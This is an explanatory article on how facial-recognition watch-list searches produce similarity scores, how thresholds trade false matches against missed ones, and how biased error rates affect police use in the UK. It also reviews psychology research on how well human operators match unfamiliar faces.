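# Human confirmation of facial-recognition matches: similarity scores, operator judgement and the second confirmer

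## How a watch-list search produces a similarity score

Facial recognition software compares images of faces. A phone uses it to check one face against one stored face. Police forces, casinos and shops use it for the harder task of searching many stored faces for a match to a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. A watch list is a set of stored faces of people someone is looking for, such as suspects, missing children or banned customers. The software gives each comparison a similarity score, a number for how alike the two images are. A human operator then looks at the two faces and decides whether they belong to the same person. Some rules require a second person to agree before anyone acts.

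Human confirmation of facial-recognition matches assumes that computers are good at narrowing millions of faces to a handful and that people are good at judging that handful. Testing either assumption requires some knowledge of what the computer produces, and its similarity score is easy to misread. Because of how the software calculates the score, 85 per cent does not mean that the match has an 85 per cent chance of being right.

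### From a face to a template

When a man walks past a camera on a police van, the software searches frames from the video for faces. It takes perhaps 5 to 20 frames per second, according to OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic science body. When it detects a face, it cuts the face out, turns and centres it so that the eyes fall in a standard position, and shrinks it. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) gives the usual size as between 112 × 112 and 256 × 256 pixels, compared with 3,000 × 4,000 for a phone photograph. Single hairs and skin pores disappear at that size, and small scars and moles often do too.

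Errors can begin at this stage. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software behind face searches of the UK's Police National Database. The testers had to go back to 28 probe images, many because the results looked odd. In some cases the software had not found the eyes, and in others a small extra face in the background had caused a false match.

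A neural network then turns the small picture into a template, a list of typically several hundred numbers, also called a feature vector or an embedding. The network's first layer weights and averages pixels to bring out coarse patterns, and each later layer recombines the output of the one before, until the result no longer resembles a face. Developers set the weights by training the network on photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, each photograph labelled with the person's identity. They adjust the network until photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce different ones. Ideally, lighting, expression, head position and age make no difference.

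Early systems compared familiar facial measurements, such as the width of the mouth. Woodrow Bledsoe's program in the 1960s used 20 such distances, after a person had marked the landmarks by hand. The individual numbers in a modern template don't correspond to measurements like these, so an operator can't tell from them why two faces scored highly.

### From two templates to a score

The comparison itself is simple. Vendors generally keep their method secret, but the National Academies describe the usual approach: treat each template as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, then measure either the distance between the tips of two arrows or the angle between the arrows. A common choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of that angle:

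cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Multiplying each number in template a by the number in the same position in template b, then adding up the products, gives a · b. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. Dividing a · b by both lengths gives 1 when the templates, pictured as arrows, point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

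Three numbers per face are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the probe is (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The watch list holds three faces, and the first belongs to the man on the pavement.

| Stored face | Template | Length | Sum of products with the probe | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the man himself | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 12 + 2 + 6 = 20 | 20 / (3 × 7) = 0.95 |
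| B, a stranger | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| C, another stranger | (2, −2, 1) | 3 | 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 / (3 × 3) = 0.44 |

A's arrow is more than twice as long as the probe's, and this has no effect, because only direction counts. (Designers who scale every template to length one can use straight-line distance d instead and get the same ranking, since d² = 2 − 2 cos.)

The system's owner can also set a threshold, the minimum score a candidate needs to be reported. At a threshold of 0.90 the system reports only A, and at 0.85 it also reports B. If A, the right man, were not on the list, the system would report no one at 0.90. With no threshold, it would still rank the remaining candidates and put B first with 0.89, with nothing in the output to show that B is the wrong man.

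Most systems compare the probe with every stored template in this way and sort the results. A sizeable minority of search algorithms use an index or a similar structure to speed up the search, and the National Academies note that the resulting scores differ from those of a series of one-to-one comparisons.

### What the operator sees in each kind of search

In a live search, the camera films passers-by and the software checks each face against the watch list. If no stored face scores above the threshold, a properly configured system immediately deletes the passer-by's image and template. If one does, the system raises an alert. OSAC recommends that the alert show the face from the video, the watch-list picture with its notes, and the whole frame, so that officers can find the person in the crowd. The operator therefore compares the face with a single watch-list picture while the person keeps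 walking. In some configurations the first frame above the threshold triggers the alert, so the logged score may be lower than a later frame would have produced, and the operator may see a worse picture. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales as users of live search in March 2026.

A retrospective search is run after an event, using a CCTV still, doorbell camera footage or a social media clip. Every force in England and Wales runs such searches, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The main store of images is the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records by POST's count. The search gives the operator a candidate list of the most similar stored faces, in order of score. In its test, the National Physical Laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 faces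 but noted that lists in real cases may be shorter.

Criminal investigators usually run these searches without a threshold, so the search returns a full list of candidates whether or not the wanted person is in the database. The false-positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return someone, is therefore 100 per cent. Investigators have reason to accept this because a threshold could also exclude the person they want. In one demonstration that the National Academies describe, testers searched a badly blurred photograph against 12 million others, and two algorithms placed the right man 16th and 42nd. A threshold high enough to keep strangers out would very probably have removed him too. Without one, someone has to reject the 15 wrong people ranked above him on the better of the two lists.

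The remaining kind of search is officer-initiated, which the Home Office calls operator-initiated. An officer photographs a person who cannot or will not give a name, and a phone app searches the picture against stored faces. South Wales and Gwent police use it, and the Metropolitan Police is running a trial. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) assumes that the app returns up to six candidates. The officer is also the operator and, unlike colleagues at a desk, can compare the candidates with the person's face directly and retake a poor photograph.

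A false match in a live or officer-initiated search affects the person in front of the camera, who can at least protest. In a retrospective search, it affects someone in the database, who may be in another city and does not know that a search took place.

### Matches, misses and decisions

A false match occurs when the system reports, or the operator confirms, two different people as the same person. A missed match occurs when both images show the same person but the system does not report the match or the operator does not confirm it. For example, the software has missed the right man if he never reaches the candidate list, and the operator has missed him if he is third on the list and the operator passes over him. An operator who passes over him and confirms the man in fourth place has made both errors in one decision.

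Software produces alerts and candidates. Confirmation is a person's decision, based on looking at the faces, that a reported match is right. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) similarly distinguishes automated facial recognition, which narrows the field to a small candidate list, from facial comparison, in which a trained human compares the images.

"Identification" has two meanings. Engineers use it for any search of one face against many, while police officers and courts use it for a conclusion about who somebody is. Running the search does not establish that conclusion, which OSAC assigns to people and not to the system. OSAC also has a separate category, "unconfirmed", for alerts that an operator judged correct although nobody went on to establish who the person was.

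Corroboration is evidence of identity that does not come from comparing faces, such as phone location records, a fingerprint or a bank card payment. Official descriptions tend to combine it with confirmation. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office factsheet with the same title as the guide, describes an investigating officer who reviews the operator's match for accuracy and considers all the available evidence. Reviewing the match is another confirmation, while considering the other evidence is corroboration. The difference matters because two people who compare the same two pictures can be misled by the same resemblance, whereas a location record does not depend on it.

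### Why the score is not a probability

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, lists the scores that four algorithms gave to a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A good algorithm should report a match.

| Algorithm | Score | How often two different people score that high | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | less than once in 2 million comparisons | strong match |
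| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | less than once in 2 million comparisons | strong match |
| Cogent Thales, 2014 | 2521 | 48 times in 100 | failed match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | once in 500 | failed match |

A score of 0.4118 is a strong match and a score of 0.562 is a failure, so anyone who read them as percentages would have trusted the wrong one.

No standard governs similarity scores. The National Academies list scales that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100, from 0 to 19,000, from 2 to 3 and from 0.6 to 0.9. The distribution of scores within a scale also varies by vendor. Some vendors' scores form a smooth hump, while others give nearly all comparisons of different people a score near the bottom of the scale and nearly all comparisons of the same person a score near the top. The National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's software on the same photographs it had used to test Cognitec's. Cognitec's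 scores lie between 0 and 1. With Idemia's software, any threshold from 3052 to 3981 separated right from wrong answers perfectly on those photographs. POST describes thresholds as values between 0 and 1, which is true of some police systems but not of Idemia's, although POST lists Idemia as a police supplier.

Rescaling adds to the confusion. Take stranger B from the worked example, with a cosine of 0.89. One vendor might show that figure unchanged. Another might map the full range from −1 to 1 onto a scale from 0 to 100, giving B a score of 94. A third might map only the range from 0.8 to 1 onto the same scale, giving B a score of 44. These vendors are invented, but a real one could use any of these methods. The second vendor's scale keeps the faces in the same order, but C scores 72 even though its arrow points well away from the probe's. Two arrows at right angles would score 50. With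 a percentage sign added, these scores look like probabilities.

If three operators see scores of 0.64, 55 and 85 per cent, nobody can tell from the figures alone which match is the strongest. The 0.64 would clear the threshold of 0.6 that POST reports for some live police systems, but it would be unremarkable with the Cognitec software, where about a third of the laboratory's searches for absent people returned someone above 0.70. The 55 could be a cosine of 0.10, close to a right angle, if the system uses the second vendor's scale, or a cosine of 0.91 if it uses the third's. The 85 per cent could likewise be 0.70 or 0.97. Comparing the three matches would require knowing how often two different people score that high on each system, with photographs of similar quality. The third column of the Lennon table gives this information, but operators do not normally see it. The National Academies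 warn that some operators nevertheless treat a score as strong or weak in itself, and that this can bias their review of the faces.

Image quality also affects the score. A sharp passport photograph and an out-of-focus picture of the same woman may score as low as two sharp photographs of unrelated women. A low score can therefore result from a poor image as well as from a comparison of two different people. Poor images can also produce high scores between different people, so a high score may be wrong too. Grother shows a face image of only 32 × 24 pixels that scored highly against a stranger's, and reports that false matches and missed matches both become more frequent as a head turns away from the camera.

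Even if a vendor supplied, with every score, the exact rate at which strangers reach it, the operator still would not know the probability that the match is right, because that also depends on how many faces the system searched and how likely the wanted person was to be among them. Suppose one stranger in 10,000 reaches a certain score against this probe, and nearly every true match does. If detectives compare the probe with a single person whom they already had good grounds to suspect, that score is strong evidence. If they search 180,000 faces, about 18 strangers will reach the same score. If the database also holds the wanted person, that makes 19 candidates, and on the score alone each has about a 5 per cent chance of being the right one. If the database does not hold the wanted person, every candidate with that score is a stranger.

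### Why large searches find lookalikes

If a stranger reaches the threshold with probability f, a search of N strangers will return about N × f of them, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at one in a million, a watch list of 1,000 faces gives a false match about once in a thousand searches, while one the size of the Police National Database would return about 16 strangers in every search. *Comparison Scores*, a page of technical documentation from the software vendor Aware, likewise explains that a larger database is more likely to contain somebody who looks like the person searched and scores above the threshold.

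The formula treats the strangers as interchangeable, but some look more like the person in the probe image than others do. A search picks out the highest scores, which, between different people, belong mostly to those who resemble each other. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, most candidates came from the same demographic category as the person in the probe image. The larger the database, the more closely the best wrong match will resemble the probe. The National Academies compare this to height. The tallest person in a group of 10,000 is taller than the tallest in a group of 1,000, though not by much. Because this growth is slow, owners of large databases need to raise their thresholds only a little to hold the error rate steady.

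The calculation is unreliable for relatives, however. NIST placed a photograph of one adult sister among those of 12 million unrelated people and searched with a photograph of the other. Every algorithm returned the sister as the most similar face. Her score was lower than a true match would normally get, so a carefully set threshold could have excluded her. A threshold cannot separate identical twins, who account for about 0.4 per cent of US births, in this way. The laboratory's volunteers included one pair, and the scores between the twins fell within the normal range for two photographs of one person. The software never mistook one twin for the other in that test, but each twin's own photograph was also in the database and could score higher. If the database held only one twin's photograph, a search with a photograph of the other would very likely return it first.

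When the photographs are decent and the database is large, false matches usually occur because two people look alike. Similar thick-framed glasses can also cause them, particularly with older algorithms, as can extreme overexposure or a face only a few pixels wide. Some apparent false matches are clerical errors, where the software has correctly matched two pictures of one person whom the database lists under two names.

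A large search makes a false match harder for the operator to spot. It removes the easy cases, such as a random stranger whom almost anybody could tell apart from the person in the probe, and puts the face that most resembles the probe at the top. The operator's one possible advantage is detail that the software discarded when it shrank the image. Scars and moles can separate even identical twins in sharp portraits, but they don't show in a blurred CCTV still.

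## Where the threshold is set and what reaches the operator

The operator sees only matches that score at or above the threshold. Raising it screens out lookalikes, but also some of the people the police are looking for. How many of each it screens out depends on the software, the photographs and the length of the watch list.

### Two overlapping sets of scores

Suppose a tester runs two batches of searches. In the first, every person searched for has a photograph in the database, and the tester records the score of each correct match. In the second, none of them do, so the tester records the highest score from each search, which always belongs to a stranger. On a graph, the strangers' scores form a hump towards the left and the correct matches' scores form another towards the right, usually with some overlap at the edges.

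A threshold is a vertical line through that graph. Strangers to the right of the line are false matches, and true matches to the left of it are missed. Moving the line to the right removes false matches but adds missed ones.

The National Physical Laboratory ran two such batches on the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. Its 401 volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The laboratory searched their photographs against about 180,000 police custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The database also held the volunteer's own picture in 3,513 searches and lacked it in 3,914. The laboratory published error rates at five thresholds, and subtracting each rate from the next gives the shape of the two humps:

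| Score | True matches per 1,000 searches for people in the database | Strangers per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.70, or nothing found | 2 | 674 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 3 | 195 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 5 | 104 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 16 | 25 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 55 | 2 |
| above 0.90 | 919 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.70, the system would find 998 of every 1,000 people in the database, but it would also return a stranger in 326 of every 1,000 searches for people who are not in it. At 0.80, the figures are 990 and 27. At 0.90, it would return no strangers but would miss 81 of every 1,000 true matches.

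Strangers outnumber true matches 299 to 8 among top candidates with similarity scores between 0.70 and 0.80, but true matches outnumber strangers 55 to 2 between 0.85 and 0.90. Both ratios assume that half of all searches are for people in the database. If only one search in 50 were, there would be about 98 strangers for every 55 true matches between 0.85 and 0.90, and an operator who confirmed every top candidate in that range would be wrong more often than right.

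How far strangers' scores overlap with those of true matches depends heavily on the software. When the National Physical Laboratory ran the same photographs through Idemia's algorithm, no stranger scored above 3051 and no true match scored below 3981. The NEC software that the Metropolitan and South Wales police use almost separated the two groups. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) reports that the highest score for a stranger was 0.653, excluding a pair of identical twins. Thirteen of roughly 4,000 true matches scored lower than that, typically because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes, but the software still ranked the right person first in all thirteen. A threshold of 0.66 would therefore have discarded correct matches that a ranked list with no threshold would have shown the operator.

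Algorithms are still improving, according to their makers. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims first place in every mugshot category of NIST's one-to-many benchmark, including searches of 12 million people, and claims to have cut its errors in the visa and border category by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. However, mugshots are posed, and most of the National Physical Laboratory's photographs were also good. With blurred CCTV stills, the scores for matching and non-matching faces move closer together, so a threshold that works well on portraits may reject the correct person.

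### What a longer watch list costs

When false alerts are rare, they increase in proportion to the length of the watch list. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) applies this rule to lists of different lengths and treats the detection rate (the share of listed people who set off a correct alert) as roughly constant.

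The Corsight test used live video of the volunteers walking past police cameras in Oxford Street, Piccadilly Circus and Cardiff in July and August 2022. Each volunteer passed the cameras about ten times, among crowds totalling about 132,000 people over five days. The laboratory later ran the recordings through the software twice. One run measured the detection rate, using a watch list that included the volunteers. The other used only the custody photographs, so every alert for a volunteer was false.

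| Threshold | Detection rate | False alerts, list of 18,000 | False alerts, list of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | fewer than 1 in 100,000 |

If a force lengthens its list from 1,800 faces to 18,000 and wants to keep false alerts at about 1 in 20,000, it has to raise the threshold from 50 to 60. It will then miss five more of every 100 people on the list who walk past.

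The false-alert columns are estimates. The laboratory counted false alerts against a list of about 180,000 faces, far longer than police use on the street, then divided by ten and by a hundred to estimate the figures for lists of about 18,000 and 1,800. It used the long list because about 4,000 walks against a list of 18,000 would have produced less than one false alert at a threshold of 55. Even with the long list, it counted only seven at 55 and two at 60. The division also assumes that the shorter lists contain the same mix of people as the long one, which matters because a passer-by's lookalikes are mostly of the same sex and ethnicity.

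### False alerts per face and per alert

Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera, and the system gives one false alert per 10,000 faces and detects 80 per cent of the people on its watch list who pass. It will produce about five false alerts. If ten listed people are in the crowd, it will also produce about eight true alerts, so 5 of the 13 alerts, or 38 per cent, will be false. If only one listed person is there, the expected number of true alerts falls to 0.8 and about 86 per cent of alerts are false, and if no listed person is there, every alert is false.

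The general formula is

share of alerts that are false = (N × f) / (N × f + L × d)

where N is the number of unlisted passers-by, f the chance of a false alert for each of them, L the number of listed people present and d the detection rate. Between the two cases only L changed. The software, the threshold and the error rate per face stayed the same. Better detection would hardly help in the case with one listed person. With a perfect d, 83 per cent of alerts would still be false. Halving f would bring the share down to 76 per cent.

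The College of Policing, which writes professional guidance for forces in England and Wales, suggests that false alerts should stay below 1 in 1,000 passers-by in most deployments. Because the limit is per passer-by, a system can meet it even when most of the alerts it sends to an operator are false. The false-alert rate in the worked example is a tenth of that limit. At 1 in 1,000, the same crowd would set off 50 false alerts, and 86 per cent of alerts would be false even with ten listed people present.

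Errors can be counted per face scanned or per alert. The rate per face is useful to somebody deciding whether to walk down a street with a camera on it, while an operator looking at an alert, or an officer about to stop someone because of it, needs the rate per alert. The same results can look negligible or worrying depending on which rate a police force publishes. Interim figures from Western Australia record about 905,000 scans, 209 alerts and 8 wrong alerts, an error rate of about 0.0009 per cent per face scanned and 3.8 per cent per alert. In London, according to POST, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, and they led to 962 arrests.

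| | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, one listed person | 5.8 | 5 | 0.01% | 86% |
| Worked example, ten listed people | 13 | 5 | 0.01% | 38% |
| Western Australia, interim | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| London, 2024–25 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |

Western Australia's error rate is three times London's per face scanned and eight times London's per alert. The gap is wider per alert because a scanned face in London was more likely to belong to somebody on the list. In one of its assessments, Essex Police published only the rate per face, which is the more flattering figure. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* quotes it as one false match in 383,000 scans. Readers can't calculate how often an alert in Essex was wrong without also knowing the number of alerts.

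London had far fewer false alerts than the laboratory test of the same make of software would predict. At a threshold of 0.60 and with 10,000 faces on the list, Mansfield expected about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by. POST's rate implies that London scanned some 3.3 million faces, which at Mansfield's rate would have produced about 550 false alerts instead of ten. Some of the gap may come from shorter watch lists, or from crowds and lists that contain fewer lookalikes than the laboratory's balanced sets. A higher threshold would also explain part of it. POST gives the threshold as 0.6, but Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Home Office has adopted 0.64, which forces may still lower. At 0.64, Mansfield recorded no false alerts and a detection rate of 79 per cent.

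Operational counts also depend on people deciding whether each alert was true or false, so a mistake that everyone involved accepts is recorded as a success. The tests avoid this problem because Mansfield knew who each volunteer was and excluded every alert for a member of the public, since nobody could say whether it was right. Operational counts cannot include listed people who walked past without an alert. If London's count of ten errors is complete, about one in every 208 alerts its operators saw was false, and errors that rare may affect how carefully people look for them.

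### One threshold, different groups

When the software compares people with strangers, it gives some groups higher similarity scores than others, so a single threshold produces more false matches for those groups. The National Physical Laboratory measured this for the Cognitec, Corsight and Idemia algorithms. The table gives the percentage of searches, or of walks past the camera, in which the software wrongly matched the person to someone on a list of about 180,000 faces.

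| Software and threshold | All | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Corsight, 50 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 2.67 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Corsight, 55 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Idemia, 2010 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Idemia, 3500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

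The rows cannot be used to rank the products, because the Corsight figures come from video and the laboratory chose a threshold of 2010 for Idemia to produce errors it could study. In each row with errors, Black women have the highest rate. At 0.80, Cognitec's rate for Black women is about a hundred times its rate for White women. At 0.70, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody 72 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for a White man. Cognitec's rate at 0.80 also differed by age, from 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties to 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

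Mansfield found a similar pattern with NEC's software. At a threshold of 0.56, 33 volunteers set off false alerts. Twenty-two of them were Black, 8 Asian and 3 White, although Black volunteers made only 29 per cent of the walks. At 0.60, no more than seven volunteers set off false alerts, too few to show a significant difference between groups. Mansfield recommended that police use 0.60 or above wherever they can.

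Raising the threshold removes unequal false matches because it removes nearly all false matches, but it can leave unequal misses. At a threshold of 0.90, Cognitec's software made no false matches, but it found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91 per cent of the White ones and 87 per cent of the Black ones. Idemia's software also had unequal misses when the National Physical Laboratory raised its threshold to 7727, far above the settings at which false matches were unequal. It found 95 per cent of Black men and 90 per cent of Black women. A missed match does not harm a suspect, but it may matter a great deal to the family of a missing person or to the victim of the crime.

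Who is wrongly placed on a candidate list also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its Cognitec results as if the probe images had the same demographic mix as arrests, with the threshold at 0.70. White men made up 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the wrong top candidates, more than any other group. Asian men made up 7 per cent of the arrests and 27 per cent of the wrong top candidates, and Black women made up 1 per cent and 9 per cent.

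The Corsight results need more caution. At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory calls the software equitable because neither detection nor false alerts differed significantly between groups. But there were only seven false alerts at that setting, too few to show whether the groups' false-alert rates differ. They came from three people, and the published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them. At 50, there were 21 false alerts and the difference between groups was significant. The laboratory judged the software inequitable at that setting for a list of 18,000 faces, because Black women would set off false alerts more often than the College of Policing's figure of 1 in 1,000.

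Essex Police runs Corsight's software at a threshold of 55. Two studies of bias in its system reached conflicting conclusions, and in 2026 the force paused its use of live facial recognition. The laboratory's figures show how two competent studies might disagree about such a system. Whether a study finds a difference can depend on whether one particular volunteer took part. It can also depend on which kind of error the study measures. At 55, the software detected 94 per cent of Black men and 86 per cent of White men, but all the false alerts fell on Black and Asian people. At the same setting, a study of detection could therefore find that the software works best for Black men, while a study of false alerts could find that it works worst for Black people.

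### The Police National Database in November 2024

Retrospective searches usually run without a threshold, but searches of the Police National Database have one. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes a change to that threshold, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's forces. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the laboratory's review had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which removed most of the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned any possible match from 56 per cent to 14 per cent.

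Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and, according to the NPCC documents, said that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The NPCC then lowered the threshold again. Wilding and Boffey say this happened the month after the increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a 2026 report by the policing inspectorate HMICFRS, says that the NPCC informed chief constables of the increase in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month.

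The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test reports 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, the higher threshold would have cut the number of searches that gave an operator something to examine from 14,000 to 3,500. Police did not necessarily lose 10,500 leads, because a possible match may be a stranger. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every stranger and only about 8 per cent of the true matches. If police images gave the same results, nearly all the possible matches that disappeared in November 2024 were false. Police images probably give worse results, because true matches score lower on poor images, so the higher threshold must have removed a larger share of true matches than it did in the laboratory. The inspectorate found that successful matches fell along with false ones, which supports the forces' complaint, but the percentages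 alone cannot show how many of each were lost.

Figures from Scotland suggest that possible matches far outnumber useful ones. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) reports that Police Scotland searched the database 3,813 times in 2023–24, before the threshold changed, and obtained 57 positive matches or leads, equal to 1.5 per cent of searches. If 56 per cent of the Scottish searches also returned at least one possible match, operators went through about 2,100 sets of results to find those 57.

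The Home Office and the NPCC declined to tell Wilding and Boffey the database's current threshold. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if the database holds their picture. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reaches that rate only at thresholds below about 0.80, where the differences between groups are large. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objects that police still use settings they know are more likely to misidentify women and Black and Asian people. According to Biometric Update, the inspectorate could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

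Part of the dilemma came from old software. The database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's product, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* gives the current version as 5.9. Cognitec says its upgrades have made matching more accurate and greatly reduced bias. The Home Office has chosen Idemia's algorithm for the new national service, and says in its *Summary* (2025) of the algorithm's test that it will base the settings on the laboratory's evidence and other sources. Idemia's software separates the scores of strangers and true matches so widely that police may be able to use a high threshold without losing many leads, but only results on real crime-scene images can confirm this.

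Until then the Home Office relies on the operator and the investigating officer to remove false matches, and says their checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had no chance to examine that claim when the NPCC lowered the threshold. The ICO complains in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it first heard of the bias in the week before publication, more than a year after police chiefs did. The laboratory did not test the claim either; its reports measure only the algorithms, not whether operators correct the bias.

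## How well people compare unfamiliar faces

To correct the software's mistakes, an operator has to tell apart faces that the software rated as similar. Psychologists have measured how well people do this, mostly without showing them a similarity score. Almost everyone finds it hard, including many people who do it for a living.

### Recognising a friend and matching a stranger

Most people easily recognise a friend in a holiday snapshot or on a bad video call because they have seen that face in many kinds of light, from many angles and over several years, and know how it changes. An operator comparing two photographs of a stranger has only those images to judge whether a wider-looking jaw in one is due to a different man, a different lens or ten years of weight gain.

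In an experiment described in *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance*, participants sorted 40 photographs into piles, one for each person they thought they saw. The photographs showed only two people, 20 times each. The 20 participants who did not know them made between 3 and 16 piles, with a median of 7.5, and none got the answer right. Participants who knew the two people made almost no mistakes. Poor image quality reduces accuracy less when the viewer knows the face. *More than a sum of parts* describes an experiment in which people who knew the men and women in poor CCTV images matched them to photographs with about 90 per cent accuracy. People who did not know them did significantly worse with the same images.

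Because people recognise friends easily, they seem to underestimate how hard it is to match unfamiliar faces. When they know a face, they expect other people to match photographs of it accurately too. Their estimates of their own ability agree only moderately with their test results, according to *Face matching and metacognition*. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) point out in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* that passport officers rarely find out whether their decisions were right, so a job that involves matching faces may not correct these misjudgements.

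Police work involves both recognising familiar faces and matching unfamiliar ones. A detective who has arrested a man five times may well recognise him in a blurred still. An operator who has only the man's custody photograph is matching a stranger's face, so the detective's success is no guide to the operator's reliability.

### Pairs of photographs

*The Glasgow Face Matching Test* (Burton, White and McNeill, 2010) introduced a standard measure of this skill. In the short version, viewers see 40 pairs of front-facing photographs taken with different cameras and say whether each pair shows one person or two. Half of the pairs show the same person, photographed a few minutes apart. The average score among 194 people was 81 per cent, or seven to eight mistakes in 40, compared with about 20 from guessing.

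That is easier than an operator's task. The photographs come from a single day, and *You shall not pass* notes that they show mostly young, light-skinned people. *GFMT2* (White, Guilbert and Varela, 2022) added different poses, expressions and camera distances, which made the test harder.

White and colleagues (2014) tested thirty officers at the Sydney Passport Office who match faces as part of their job. Students came to each officer's desk one at a time with numbered cards. The officer typed in the number, saw a photograph on a laptop for up to ten seconds and decided whether it showed the student. The students could not see the screen, so their behaviour could not give away the answer. The officers rejected 6 per cent of the genuine photographs and accepted 14 per cent of the false ones.

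The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers chose each image of the wrong person from a group of just 17 people. Someone using a borrowed passport would look for a closer resemblance, and a search of the Police National Database draws its lookalikes from millions of faces.

Two years later the researchers compared 27 officers with 38 students on pairs of photographs, some of them from driving licences and passports. Overall, participants correctly judged 71 per cent of the same-person pairs and 89 per cent of the different-person pairs. They missed true matches more often than they accepted false ones, probably because people's appearance changes over time but strangers don't come to look more alike. The officers took much longer than the students but did better in only one of the four conditions, recognising the same person in a new photograph and an official one. On the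 Glasgow test, officers averaged 79 per cent, slightly below the general population, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Why candidate lists are harder

A retrospective search presents the operator with a list instead of a pair. For *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) built such lists from real Australian passport applications. For each applicant, Cognitec software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar strangers. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to say whether the applicant was on the list and, if so, pick the right face.

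Thirty-six students judged 45 per cent of the lists correctly when the applicant was over 40, 41 per cent when the applicant was an adolescent or young adult, and 39 per cent when the applicant was a child. In a second experiment, 48 untrained people scored 47.6 per cent, and 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their job scored 48.1 per cent. Somebody who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent. The only group that did clearly better was seven facial examiners, specialists who make slow and detailed comparisons in suspected fraud cases, who scored 69 per cent.

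Having more faces to compare may explain part of the difficulty, but the evidence is mixed. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, report two earlier studies by one research team. In the first, people scored about the same with ten candidates (82 per cent) as with one (79 per cent). In the second, people scored 66 per cent with ten and 84 per cent with one.

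Age differences explain another part. The older photographs of adult applicants were taken nearly ten years earlier on average, and faces change in that time. But ageing cannot explain the errors on lists that did not include the applicant, which were about as frequent. White and colleagues (2015) attribute those errors to the software's choice of strangers. In an earlier experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people picked the similar faces from a much smaller collection, and viewers made about 30 per cent errors with lists of ten. Software that picks from a million photographs finds closer lookalikes. Fysh and Bindemann (2022), in *Understanding face matching*, likewise found a strong link between how similar two faces look and how accurately people judge them.

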